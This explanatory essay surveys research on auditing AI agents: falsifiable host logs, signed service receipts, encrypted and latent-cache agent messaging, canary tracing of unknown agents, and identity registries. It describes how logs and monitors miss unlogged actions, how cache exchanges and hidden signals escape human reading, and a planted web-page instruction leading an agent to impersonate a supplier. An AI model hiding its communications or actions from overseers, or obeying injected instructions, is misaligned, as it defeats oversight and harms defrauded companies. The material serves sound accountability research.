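An agent can keep its own notes, but the main log usually comes from its host, the software that passes messages to the model and runs its tool calls. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 widely used frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the host. They then made one host, the coding tool aider, falsify its log as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model did not write in another 14. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the host falsified the log before hashing it.

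This can also happen by accident. An unmodified version of SWE-agent, another coding tool, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither it nor the rejection.

Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, and careful readers missed most of the changes. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

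A second log, kept outside the host, worked much better. It recorded all traffic between the host and the model, as well as every process started and file changed. Comparing the two logs exposed missing and invented entries in the host's log. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The model's provider had also stored the 708 model calls from these runs, and its copies matched the outside log byte for byte. If an operator had rewritten the outside log, a comparison with the provider's copies, which the operator couldn't access, would have revealed the change.

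The second log can still miss tampering if it records only the model's traffic. In another experiment, the host changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the recorded traffic contained the same false result. The outside log also held the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the software test had failed.

| Who writes the log | What it is good for | What it can miss |
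|---|---|---|
| The agent | its stated reasons and plans | anything it omits or invents |
| The host | model replies and tool calls | its own omissions and inventions |
| An outside gateway | requests and payments that pass through it | reasons, and actions by another route |

Hardware attestation can make a host's log more credible. A security component in the computer measures the running software, typically by hashing it, and signs the result with a protected key. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose attaching this evidence to a log entry, so that an auditor can check which program produced the entry and how that program was configured. A firm then can't secretly replace the approved logger with a doctored one. But attestation doesn't show that the approved program logs everything. SWE-agent would have passed such a check, since it dropped those replies while running exactly as released.

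### Receipts from the other side

The service an agent calls is also well placed to keep a record. Sello, the protocol in Figuera's paper, has that service sign a receipt for every request. If the bank used Sello, a transfer would work as follows.

1. The payment agent presents an authorisation token, which contains the company's public encryption key.
2. The bank carries out or refuses the transfer and writes a receipt with the outcome, the time, and digests of the request and response.
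3. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, signs it and sends it to a public transparency log.
4. The company later looks up all receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the payment agent nor the firm that runs it has the bank's key, so neither can forge a receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes. These times exclude submitting the receipt to a public log, which the bank could do after answering the agent.

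Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems and concludes that none of the seven has receipts signed by the service being called. That seems too harsh on Signet, since Figuera describes its server as signing responses with the server's own key. In most of the others, the agent's operator controls the signing key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that issues receipts as QR codes, 94% of which remained readable after forwarding, screenshots and similar handling. However, each receipt is authenticated by a tag made with a shared key, so anyone who can check a receipt could also have made it.

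The main obstacle to Sello is adoption. According to Figuera, no service was issuing its receipts in May 2026, and a bank has little reason to produce evidence for its customers' disputes unless a customer demands it or a law requires it. A bank that colluded with the payments firm could also sign a false receipt. If the log's operator returned only ten of twenty receipts, all ten would verify, and the company wouldn't notice that ten were missing. To guard against this, the company could download the whole log or have the bank submit receipts to several logs.

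### Missing entries and false ones

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm which states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. It contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

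Without the gateway, nobody would know about the fourth email. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's log alone can never confirm the firm's statement. The log can be identical whether the agent sent only approved emails or also sent an unapproved one without logging it. An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same conclusion in both cases, and so can't safely confirm the statement in either. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the entries that somebody submitted.

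Disproving the statement takes less evidence than confirming it. An auditor can disprove it with one email that the agent definitely sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include that email. To confirm the statement, the auditor needs a gateway that no email can bypass.

A complete log can also contain false information. In the payment example, every digest would match, and the witnesses could correctly certify that nobody had altered the account number since the researcher sent it. The company would have to check with the supplier to find out that the number was wrong.

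## When private channels hide what agents did

An outside recorder, such as a gateway, can only log what it can read. With ordinary TLS, each agent has an encrypted connection to the gateway, which decrypts every message, can log it, and encrypts it again for the next agent. With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating agents hold the keys, so the gateway forwards messages it can't read.

Companies can already encrypt messages between agents end to end. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) describes SLIM, a messaging system that does this with Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for group conversations. The software that hosts each agent can still log the text, because the model has to receive it in readable form. But in a dispute, those logs belong to the parties involved, and third parties no longer have a readable record.

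### What an overseer can still see

Suppose the agents in the payment example encrypt all their messages end to end and send them through a gateway run by the company's auditor. The times and sizes below are invented.

| Time | Sender and receiver | Size | Content, which the gateway can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | researcher to buyer | 1.9 KB | account 40-1182 for invoice 4711 |
| 10:02:09 | buyer to each reviewer | 2.3 KB | request to check the payment |
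| 10:02:11 | each reviewer to buyer | 0.4 KB | approval |
| 10:02:14 | buyer to payment agent | 1.1 KB | order to pay €4,200 |

The auditor can tell from the first three columns that the buyer heard from the researcher and all three reviewers before it ordered the payment. The reviewers took two seconds to answer, which suggests they didn't check much. But the auditor can't see which account number the researcher sent, whether the reviewers approved or refused, or whether any of them added a warning.

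Dangol measured how much such patterns reveal, using real traffic from agents doing nine kinds of task. Given only the addresses, times, sizes and directions of the messages, a classifier identified the kind of task correctly 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Given only the first 30% of each workflow, it was right 37% of the time. It couldn't recognise workflows whose shape was missing from its training data. This is a serious limit for investigators, since agents that cause an accident may well be doing something new.

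*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews similar work on encrypted traffic between agents and the models they call. One method identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses and no false identifications. Another identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Both methods give probable identifications, and neither connects the traffic to a particular user or running program. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) also covers teams of agents, but its observer sees only traffic between agents and models, not traffic between the agents themselves. *ANT* (2026) provides 276,417 recorded network flows for testing whether traffic alone reveals risky behaviour, which would help auditors who can't or shouldn't read the content.

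### Why companies have reason to encrypt

The company could forbid end-to-end encryption between agents, but it has good reasons to allow encryption. The messages in the payment example contain prices and suppliers' bank details, and other agents handle medical or personnel records. Encryption also helps protect the agents from manipulation, because an outsider who could read the reviewers' messages would learn which checks to prepare for.

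An observer can interfere with agents' work using only the pattern of their messages. In one of Dangol's tests, an observer who recognised a workflow from its opening took a competing action before the agents had finished, and won nearly every time. Few companies can observe this much traffic, but three hosting providers served 75% of 1,424 public addresses at which agents can reach tools. Changing the agents' identifiers for every interaction and evening out the size and timing of messages reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, but would also remove most of what the auditor can learn from the log.

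A readable archive of every message is itself dangerous, because one break-in would expose all the company's suppliers and prices, and whoever runs the archive can read other people's messages without anyone noticing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct what an agent did, which doesn't require anyone to read everything all the time.

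Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes keeping the content private and publishing only a commitment to it on a blockchain. In a simple version, a company with a message $m$ picks a random value $r$ and publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. The random value matters because an outsider could otherwise hash the words "approve" and "refuse" and see which digest matched. If a dispute arises, the company reveals $r$ and $m$, and anyone can check that the message hasn't changed since publication. This works only if the company has kept the message and is willing to show it.

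### Messages that their sender can deny

Some secure channels are designed to leave the receiver without proof of what the sender wrote. The best-known is Off-the-Record Messaging (OTR), which Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer proposed in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* in 2004. PGP is a program for encrypting and signing email. Heaton explains in *Off-The-Record Messaging part 2* that anyone who gets a signed email can verify it with the sender's public key, including someone who hacked the recipient or a journalist the recipient forwarded it to. Goldberg (2007) compares OTR to a conversation in a closed room, after which neither person can prove what the other said.

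If Alice and Bob use OTR, the protocol works roughly as follows:

1. They exchange temporary public values, from which both compute the same secret keys.
2. They use long-term key pairs to check each other's identity. Without this check, an eavesdropper could set up a separate key with each of them and pass messages between them, as Heaton describes in *Off-The-Record Messaging part 3*.
3. They encrypt each message and attach a message authentication code made with a shared key.
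4. They replace their keys often and delete the old encryption keys. They publish the old authentication keys, so that anyone could have forged the earlier messages.

As with any code made with a shared key, Bob can be sure that Alice wrote the message but can't prove it to anyone else. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strictly Off The Record…* (2004), OTR's developers also supplied a toolkit for forging messages, to make it even harder to prove that a message came from its apparent author.

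*Multi-party Off-the-Record Messaging* (Goldberg, Ustaoğlu and colleagues, 2009) lists whistleblowers, informants, dissidents and journalists among the people who most need such deniability. Proof of what they wrote could be used to punish them. When a company's agent orders a payment, however, the bank wants assurance that the company can't disown the order later. If the data firm's researcher sent its account number over OTR, the buyer's copy would prove nothing to an arbitrator. Unlike PGP, OTR was designed to let people talk without creating evidence, but companies may need that evidence to settle a dispute.

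Deleting the encryption keys gives the channel forward secrecy, so someone who records the encrypted traffic and later obtains the long-term keys still can't read it. This protects Alice and Bob from a thief, but it also prevents the auditor from decrypting the traffic that the gateway stored, even if both firms hand over every key they still have.

Even when messages are deniable, an arbitrator may still believe the buyer's log if the data firm's own files contain the same number or an independent record agrees with it. Dangol also wants agents to be able to deny that they took part in an exchange at all, which would help an operator stay anonymous. A company that only wants to keep outsiders from reading its messages doesn't need deniability. Its agents can sign each message and encrypt the signed text, and the receiver can still prove who sent it.

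### Giving an overseer limited access

**The overseer as a group member.** The company could add its auditor to the encrypted conversation. In MLS, the members of a group share encryption keys that change whenever someone joins or leaves, and each member signs its messages before encrypting them. For invoice 4711, the company would create a group with the researcher, the buyer and an audit program. The member list is visible to all three, so the data firm knows about the audit. The audit program receives every message with the sender's signature, and the delivery service can't read them.

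The data firm has to trust the auditor not to misuse or leak what it reads, and the auditor's store becomes an attractive target for theft. Creating a separate group for each invoice at least limits which conversations the auditor can join. The design fails if the researcher and the buyer open another group without the auditor. A gateway could detect the unaudited group by looking for traffic that belongs to no audited group, but it couldn't recover the messages.

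**Split-key access.** The auditor may need to read messages only after something has gone wrong. In that case, the agents can encrypt a copy of each message for an archive that no single party can open. The archive's private key is a secret number $k$, which the company divides using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. It picks a random number $a$ and a large prime $p$, and computes points on a line:

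$$f(x) = k + ax \pmod p.$$

The auditor gets $f(1)$, the data firm $f(2)$ and an outside lawyer $f(3)$. Any two points determine the line, and therefore $k$. With $p=97$, $k=42$ and $a=17$, the shares are 59, 76 and 93, and the auditor and the data firm can together calculate $2 \times 59 - 76 = 42$. The auditor alone learns nothing about $k$ from 59, because for every possible $k$ there is a value of $a$ that would produce that share. A real system uses far larger numbers.

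The parties have to trust that no two holders will secretly cooperate, that at least two will still have their shares when an investigator needs them, and that whoever split the key deleted the original. Once two holders have put $k$ together, they can read everything encrypted for it, so the company should use a new key for each invoice or each day.

A dishonest researcher could also send one account number to the buyer and archive another. To prevent this, the researcher can encrypt the message once with a fresh key, then encrypt that key separately for the buyer and for the archive. If the researcher also gives the buyer the random values it used, the buyer can repeat the encryption of the key for the archive and reject the message if the result differs. This check doesn't help if the buyer is colluding with the researcher.

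**Message franking.** Here nobody outside the conversation can read a message unless the receiver reports it. Facebook introduced the idea so that users of its encrypted messenger could report abuse, and Paul Grubbs, Jiahui Lu and Thomas Ristenpart gave it a formal definition in 2017. If the researcher and the buyer used a messaging service with franking, the account number would travel like this:

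1. The researcher picks a random value $r$ and computes the commitment $c = H(r \,\|\, m)$. It encrypts $m$ and $r$ for the buyer, and gives the encrypted text and $c$ to the service.
2. The service can't read $m$. Using a secret key $k_s$ that only it holds, it computes a tag $t = \mathrm{MAC}(k_s, (c, \text{sender}, \text{receiver}, \text{time}))$ and delivers everything to the buyer.
3. The buyer decrypts $m$ and $r$, recomputes the commitment, and rejects the message if it doesn't match $c$.
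4. If the money goes missing, the buyer sends $m$, $r$, $c$ and $t$ to the service, which recomputes the commitment and the tag.

If both match, the service can confirm that the researcher's account sent this exact message. The buyer can't report a different account number, because it would need another text with the same commitment. The check in step 3 prevents the researcher from sending a message that the buyer will accept but can't report.

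Everyone has to trust that the service identified the sender correctly and kept $k_s$ secret. Only the service can check the tag, so an arbitrator has to rely on the result it reports. If the service signed the commitment instead, anyone could check the signature, which would suit the two firms but remove the deniability that private users may want. In later designs, a moderator separate from the messaging service can check reports.

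The protocol design behind Facebook's own version was sound, but it needed encryption that ties the encrypted data to a single key. To save time, Facebook encrypted images and videos with a standard method that doesn't do this. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fast Message Franking* that a malicious user could exploit this flaw to send an offensive image that the recipient was unable to report.

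Franking also works only if the receiver wants to complain. The receiver is likely to after a wrong payment, since the company has lost money. But franking doesn't help if both agents, or their operators, would prefer that nobody found out. In that case, the company needs an overseer who receives a copy without relying on anyone to cooperate afterward.

### Messages in a form that people can't read

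An investigator can have every message, complete and unencrypted, and still not know what the agents told one another. As a language model reads, it stores long lists of numbers from its internal computation in a key-value cache, a working memory that it consults when producing each new word. One agent can give this cache to another instead of writing a message.

Agents share caches instead of text for efficiency. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which each agent reasons without writing words and adds its cache to the front of the next agent's. Only the last agent produces text. On nine benchmarks, this cut output tokens by 70.8–83.7% and made the system 4 to 4.3 times as fast. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6%, but when agents worked in sequence, the average gain over exchanging text was 2.8%. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and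 colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache for another model to use. This was about 3.1–5.4% more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast.

*Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 such methods. They generally require access to the models' internals, so a company that rents its model through an ordinary interface can't use them. Liu recommends text wherever people need to review the messages or the agents belong to different organisations, so the researcher and the buyer in the payment example would probably keep using text. The three reviewers are better candidates for sharing caches because they run on one model inside one company.

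If they did, the company's log might record that reviewer 1 sent reviewer 2 several hundred megabytes of numbers, and that reviewer 2 then approved the payment. Even if the log were complete and tamper-evident, nobody could tell from it whether reviewer 1 had raised a doubt. The methods for finding a decisive step in a transcript would have no text to examine for that exchange.

Adding a readable summary to a private channel doesn't by itself show what the agents did. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested agents that sent a coordinator a short text along with about 279 MB of cache per question. The text could look plausible even when someone had altered the cache. They added a manifest, an authenticated list that ties together the sender, the session, the model, the text and a digest of the cache. Checks against the manifest accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected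 all 295 that had been altered on the way. *KVMARK* (2026) uses a watermark in the cache to reveal tampering.

These checks show that the cache arrived as it was sent. If the sending agent produced a misleading cache, the manifest would still be valid. Brito and Baquero also use a shared key, so an arbitrator can't tell from the manifest which side made it.

### Testing and decoding a hidden message

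Replay can show whether a cache mattered even if nobody can read it. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave one agent some invented facts and asked another agent multiple-choice questions about them. On their main model, the second agent answered every question correctly when it had the first agent's cache. With a cache that lacked the relevant facts, it got 23–25% right, about what guessing would give, which shows that the first agent's cache had carried the information.

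On standard benchmarks, by contrast, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, replacing the cache with one from another question changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points on the main family of models. In one medical test, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed some cache, but it didn't matter much which. An investigator who only removed reviewer 1's message and saw reviewer 2 change its vote might therefore wrongly attribute the change to the message's content.

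A channel can also have two effects that cancel out. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that passing a cache lowered one model's accuracy on school maths problems by only 1.00 point. A cache from an unrelated problem lowered it by 6.17 points, so the right content recovered 5.17 points. Both experiments measured averages over many questions. They show how to test a channel, but testing its effect on a single vote would take many reruns.

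An investigator needs another model to interpret the contents of a cache. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small model that answers factual questions from the cache and compares the answers with the sender's public statement. It detected 93.1% of substituted messages, with false alarms on about 5% of honest ones. The test messages were artificial and contained known facts, and the method failed against tampering designed to evade it. It also requires someone to know which questions to ask.

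Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a model describes an internal state in English, and another copy tries to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and that generating hundreds of tokens for each state takes too much compute to do at every step of a long transcript. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can contain enough clues to identify a state and still explain it wrongly. An arbitrator should treat such a description as a lead to check against other evidence.

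*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about recovering hidden reasoning. It studied single models that reason without words. Where the hidden steps were needed for a correct answer, researchers could recover the expected reasoning in up to 65–93% of cases. When they didn't know the expected reasoning in advance, they found a verified version for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which are the ones investigators mostly deal with.

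As a compromise, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with the hidden message and binding the two both cryptographically and in meaning. A manifest can provide the cryptographic link, but the link in meaning still depends on models that read hidden messages imperfectly, such as Wang and colleagues' model. *HyLaT* (2026) combines text and internal states in this way, and its agents used both when writing their replies, so the text alone may not explain a decision.

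For the payment, the company could require agents to send account numbers, votes and transfer orders as signed text, and have each reviewer state in text what it checked. It could then verify those statements against the invoice files, even if the reviewers also shared caches. Readable text isn't a full guarantee, because agents can hide signals to one another in ordinary-looking messages, a risk that Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) mention in *Beyond the Transcript*.

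## Tracing an unknown agent back to its operator

So far, the company has known whose agents it was dealing with and whom to ask for records, but victims often know neither. Suppose a stranger's agent poses as the supplier and emails the accounts department, asking a clerk to change the bank account on file. The company has the emails and the new account number but doesn't know who runs the agent.

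If the agent uses a model hosted by a vendor, the vendor holds the missing evidence in logs that link every input and output to a customer's account. But thousands of sessions may be running at once, and the vendor doesn't know which one is writing to this company. Hugging Face and OpenAI likewise each had part of the evidence after the July 2026 attack. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Ruben Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can connect such records case by case, using legal orders and financial trails, but they expect agents to cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them this way. A watermark in the agent's text wouldn't identify the operator, because it identifies at best the model, which many customers share.

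### Planting a signal in what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose putting a searchable signal, which they call a canary, into the agent's input. For the fraudulent emails, their protocol would work like this:

1. The company reports the emails to an authority that the vendors recognise, such as a police unit. The authority replies to the agent in the clerk's name and includes an invented case number, RF-83K2Q.
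2. The authority notes when the agent received the reply. It sends the case number and a short time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the inputs of all sessions active in that window. The agent has to show the email to its model in order to answer it, so the case number turns up in one session.
4. The vendor looks up the account behind that session. It can warn the customer, suspend the account or pass the result to the authority for legal proceedings.

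The authority sees no unrelated sessions, and operators don't have to register their agents beforehand.

Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to guess where they will go next and leave the signal there. If an agent is moving through a company's servers, the authority can put a marked file on the server it expects the agent to reach next and set an alarm for when something opens the file. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the file and the trace fails, but nobody is falsely accused.

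An exact code is easy to find but also easy to lose. Ordinary software may summarise the email, or mishear the code in a phone call, before the text reaches the model. The alternative is a signal carried by meaning or style, such as an angry tone or a particular way of framing a request. Many conversations contain an angry customer, so the authority secretly picks a combination $K$ of $k$ properties from a longer list and writes all of them into its replies. If $P(x)$ is the set of properties that the vendor's classifier detects in session $x$, the session matches when

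$$|P(x) \cap K| \ge m.$$

With $k=5$ and $m=3$, for example, the trace still works if two of the five properties get lost.

### How well the search works

The researchers tested both kinds of signal on conversations, web pages and an agent that solved 15 hacking exercises. The search found every exact code that reached the model. On web pages, codes in the eight best places reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when a second language model first extracted the page's content.

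The table shows the results for combinations of five properties, with no attempt at evasion.

| Setting | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The conversations were synthetic, and the detection rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 28 marked sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked texts were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made detection look better than it is.

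Even a low rate of false matches is a problem when the vendor searches many sessions. If 100,000 conversations are active in the time window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 1,500 innocent matches along with the fraudulent one. A stricter rule, which required six matches out of nine, had a false-match rate of 0.20%. That would reduce the innocent matches to about 200, but the rule found only 79.0% of the marked conversations.

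The authority could also repeat the test in later emails with new combinations. If false matches were independent, about 22 innocent conversations would match twice and probably none three times, while the fraudulent one would have about a 90% chance of matching all three times. False matches are unlikely to be independent, though, because an innocent conversation that happens to contain many of the listed properties will keep matching. Chocron and colleagues describe the vendor's result as a ranked list of candidates for someone to review. That seems right for meaning-based signals, which are much weaker evidence than a long random code in a single session.

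The amount of computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In a benchmark with 2,000 to 13,000 documents, exact search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and comparing tokens was about twice as fast as comparing characters. To use meaning-based signals, the vendor must run a classifier on every active session, though it may be able to reuse internal model data it already stores for safety checks.

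An operator who expects such a search can filter or rewrite what the agent reads. Exact codes don't survive deliberate rewriting. Meaning-based signals survive it better, but how much better depends on the setting and on what the operator knows about the method. In the tests, filtering also removed information the agent needed, which made it worse at its own task.

The protocol can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware. Otherwise, tracing depends on the vendor keeping logs, searching them honestly and not warning the customer. The authority also needs a lawful basis for the request and a way to get its text into the agent's input.

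### Identifying agents in advance

Agents could instead carry identifiers from the start. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier, much as an airline can identify a particular Boeing 747, and letting anyone who deals with the instance look up information about it. They consider this most worthwhile for agents that make payments or contact people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an identifier would also let someone stop one harmful agent without blocking the rest, but attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

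An agent's identifier also has to be usable outside the organisation that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one domain, from global ones. A payments firm may call its agent "agent 12", but a bank dealing with that agent needs an identifier that also identifies the firm.

An agent can sign its web requests to prove that an identifier is its own. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an internet standard from 2024, specifies how to sign selected parts of a request. The website needs the agent's public key to verify the signature. *DNS-Native AI Agent Naming and Resolution* (Cui, 2025) proposes publishing such keys in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, but that draft expired in June 2026.

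Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, derive the identifier from the public key $P$ itself:

$$\text{ID} = \text{context} \,\|\, \mathrm{base32}(\mathrm{ripemd160}(\mathrm{sha256}(P))).$$

The context specifies the type of key, the two inner functions are hash functions, and base32 turns the result into letters and digits. Only the holder of the matching private key can prove ownership of the identifier. This proof doesn't show who the holder is, so Duda and colleagues base trust on the provider that manages the agent and on the provider's domain name. If the data firm's researcher signs under the firm's domain, the company at least knows which firm to contact.

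China has started issuing identifiers for AI agents through registries. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that seven national guidance standards for connecting agents came with a first batch of more than 2,000 agent identity codes. A separate network run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology began trial operation in Xiamen in September, after starting in Beijing. It offers registration, identity checks and address lookup, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).

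The agent that sent the fraudulent emails would probably not be in any registry, because its operator has no reason to enrol it. A bank can refuse requests from unregistered agents, but an accounts department has to read email from strangers. Registries therefore mainly help investigators trace agents whose operators want others to trust them. Investigators still need something like the log search to trace other agents.

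### China's split identity layer

A registry usually lets somebody see who runs each agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Chinese system, which registers a verified person or organisation behind each agent but hides the name from every business the agent deals with. The writers include people from the institutions that run the system, and Yifan He has a commercial interest in the joint venture that operates it. They wrote before the public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they have no data on how the system works in practice.

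Suppose a bookkeeper named Lin wants an agent to pay her clients' bills.

1. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning commission, sends Lin to the online identity service of the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry checks her identity, including her face.
2. The ministry confirms to SIC that she is a real person and supplies a reference number, say 7731, but not her name. Any other service would get a different number for her.
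3. Lin registers her agent's public key with SIC, which issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind the key. The credential contains neither her name nor 7731.
4. When the agent orders a payment, it shows the bank a fresh proof based on this credential. The bank checks the proof and keeps it.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) also gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. The knowledge is then divided as follows.

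| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 7731 is Lin | which agents belong to 7731 |
| SIC | which agents belong to 7731 | who 7731 is |
| CNNIC | the agent's address and public key | the reference number and the name |
| The bank | this agent ordered the payment, and a verified person stands behind it | the reference number and the name |

If the agent steals money, a legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number behind it, then orders the ministry to name the person with that number. Only the legal authority learns both halves. He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. (Companies go through the same process, except that the check uses the state's register of organisations.)

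The split protects against thieves and businesses. SIC's database lists agents and the ministry's lists names, so someone who copied only one of them couldn't match agents to names. The bank never receives the name, so it can't sell or leak it.

It offers much less protection against the state. Both agencies belong to the same government. The law restricts tracing, but no technical barrier prevents it. A government that can give orders to both agencies can identify one person or, if the law allows it, everyone. He et al. acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge whether China's courts restrain that power enough.

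Abuse would also be hard to detect. Each agency can log its own step, but nobody can currently combine the two logs into a record of full traces, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the secret. The system doesn't notify the person identified. The paper suggests an independent oversight body with access to both logs and published statistics on how often traces occur, but neither exists yet.

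Even a proper trace can fail to identify who ran an agent or which agent acted. The ministry checks Lin only once, and she can then register any number of agents. A fraudster could pay her to register his, and the trace would correctly lead to Lin. If her agent starts sub-agents that share its key, their actions are indistinguishable in the record. SIC can also see that all her agents belong to one person. Because each agent keeps the same address everywhere, the businesses it deals with can combine their records about it.

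Registration is voluntary under current law, so the system covers only agents whose owners choose to register or whose counterparties require it. A victim can find out who was responsible only by persuading the authorities to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this restriction because any private way to unmask an operator would also be open to the businesses the design is meant to keep out.

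### Group signatures

Cryptographers have long studied revocable anonymity, in which people stay anonymous unless a designated party identifies them. One tool for this is the group signature, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Suppose several payments firms form a group for their agents. An issuer admits the members and gives each agent $i$ its own signing key $gsk_i$, while the whole group has a single public key $gpk$. An opener holds a secret opening key $ok$. In simplified form, the scheme has four operations:

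$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma &= \mathrm{Sign}(gsk_i, m) && \text{agent } i \text{ signs the order } m,\\
&\mathrm{Verify}(gpk, m, \sigma) && \text{the bank checks that a member signed},\\
(i, \pi) &= \mathrm{Open}(ok, m, \sigma) && \text{the opener names the signer and gives a proof } \pi,\\
&\mathrm{Judge}(gpk, m, \sigma, i, \pi) && \text{anyone checks the proof}.
\end{aligned}$$

The bank learns that some member's agent signed the payment order, but not which member's. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets out the two main guarantees: nobody without the opening key can identify the signer, and no member can make a valid signature that the opener can't trace. With the proof $\pi$, a court could check the opener's answer itself, whereas in the Chinese system it has to take the ministry's word that 7731 is Lin.

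But a single opener could secretly identify the signer of every payment. A safer design splits the opening key so that several holders must cooperate, like the split archive key that lets an auditor read encrypted messages. Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath proposed such a scheme in 2006. He et al. concede that it protects better against abuse than their own system, but object that managing shared keys nationwide is difficult, that a legitimate trace fails if too few holders are available, and that the state would probably appoint the holders anyway. The last objection depends on who chooses the holders. It would be harder to get a court, an industry association and a civil liberties group to abuse the key together than two government agencies.

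Some group signatures are linkable: anyone can tell when two signatures come from the same member without learning which member it is. If the three reviewers in the payment example signed this way, the buyer would see that all three approvals came from one key. Linkability reduces privacy, because the buyer can build a profile of each reviewer, and opening one signature effectively identifies the signer of all the linked ones (*Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026)). A related tool, the ring signature, has no opener. This gives signers stronger anonymity, but nobody can identify the culprit from the signature after a fraud.

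### Privacy, and what a name proves

Flanagan questions whether services need to identify agents as often as they assume, because proof of authority may be enough. Agents can also reveal more about a person than web browsing does, because their instructions contain that person's aims and limits. Someone who uses an agent to manage a medical condition, or because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, may not want every service to know.

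The Chinese ministry's online ID for people has already met such suspicion. The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* cites a claim that the pilot cut user data collection by 89%, while social media users speculated that the ID would make it easier to monitor what they do online. Both could be true, since businesses can receive less data while the state can connect it more easily.

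Authorities could be similarly tempted to misuse searches of vendors' logs. One could place a distinctive phrase on a dissident website and ask vendors which accounts' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests, record them for audit, and review matches before acting. A vendor could reasonably be stricter about signals on public pages, which many innocent people's agents may read, than about a code sent to one agent during a fraud.

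Suppose the search for RF-83K2Q leads to the account of a small marketing firm. The firm may have run the fraud, or a thief may have used its account. The firm's agent may also have been doing legitimate work until it read an instruction planted on a web page. In that last case, Chocron and colleagues hold the operator's account responsible for the session but regard the outside attacker as the immediate cause. The vendor's log may help distinguish these cases because it contains both what the model read and what it wrote. If a web page with an instruction to pose as a supplier appears just before the first fraudulent email, an investigator could replay the session without that page and check whether the agent still sends the email.

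## Who answers for what the agents did

Even after an investigator establishes which agent caused a loss and who operates it, somebody still has to decide who pays. Suppose the company in the payment example runs only the buyer itself, and rents its researcher from the data firm and its three reviewers from a software firm. The €4,200 for invoice 4711 has gone to a stranger, and the investigator concludes that the researcher's wrong number caused the loss. The researcher is software, so it owns nothing and nobody can sue it.

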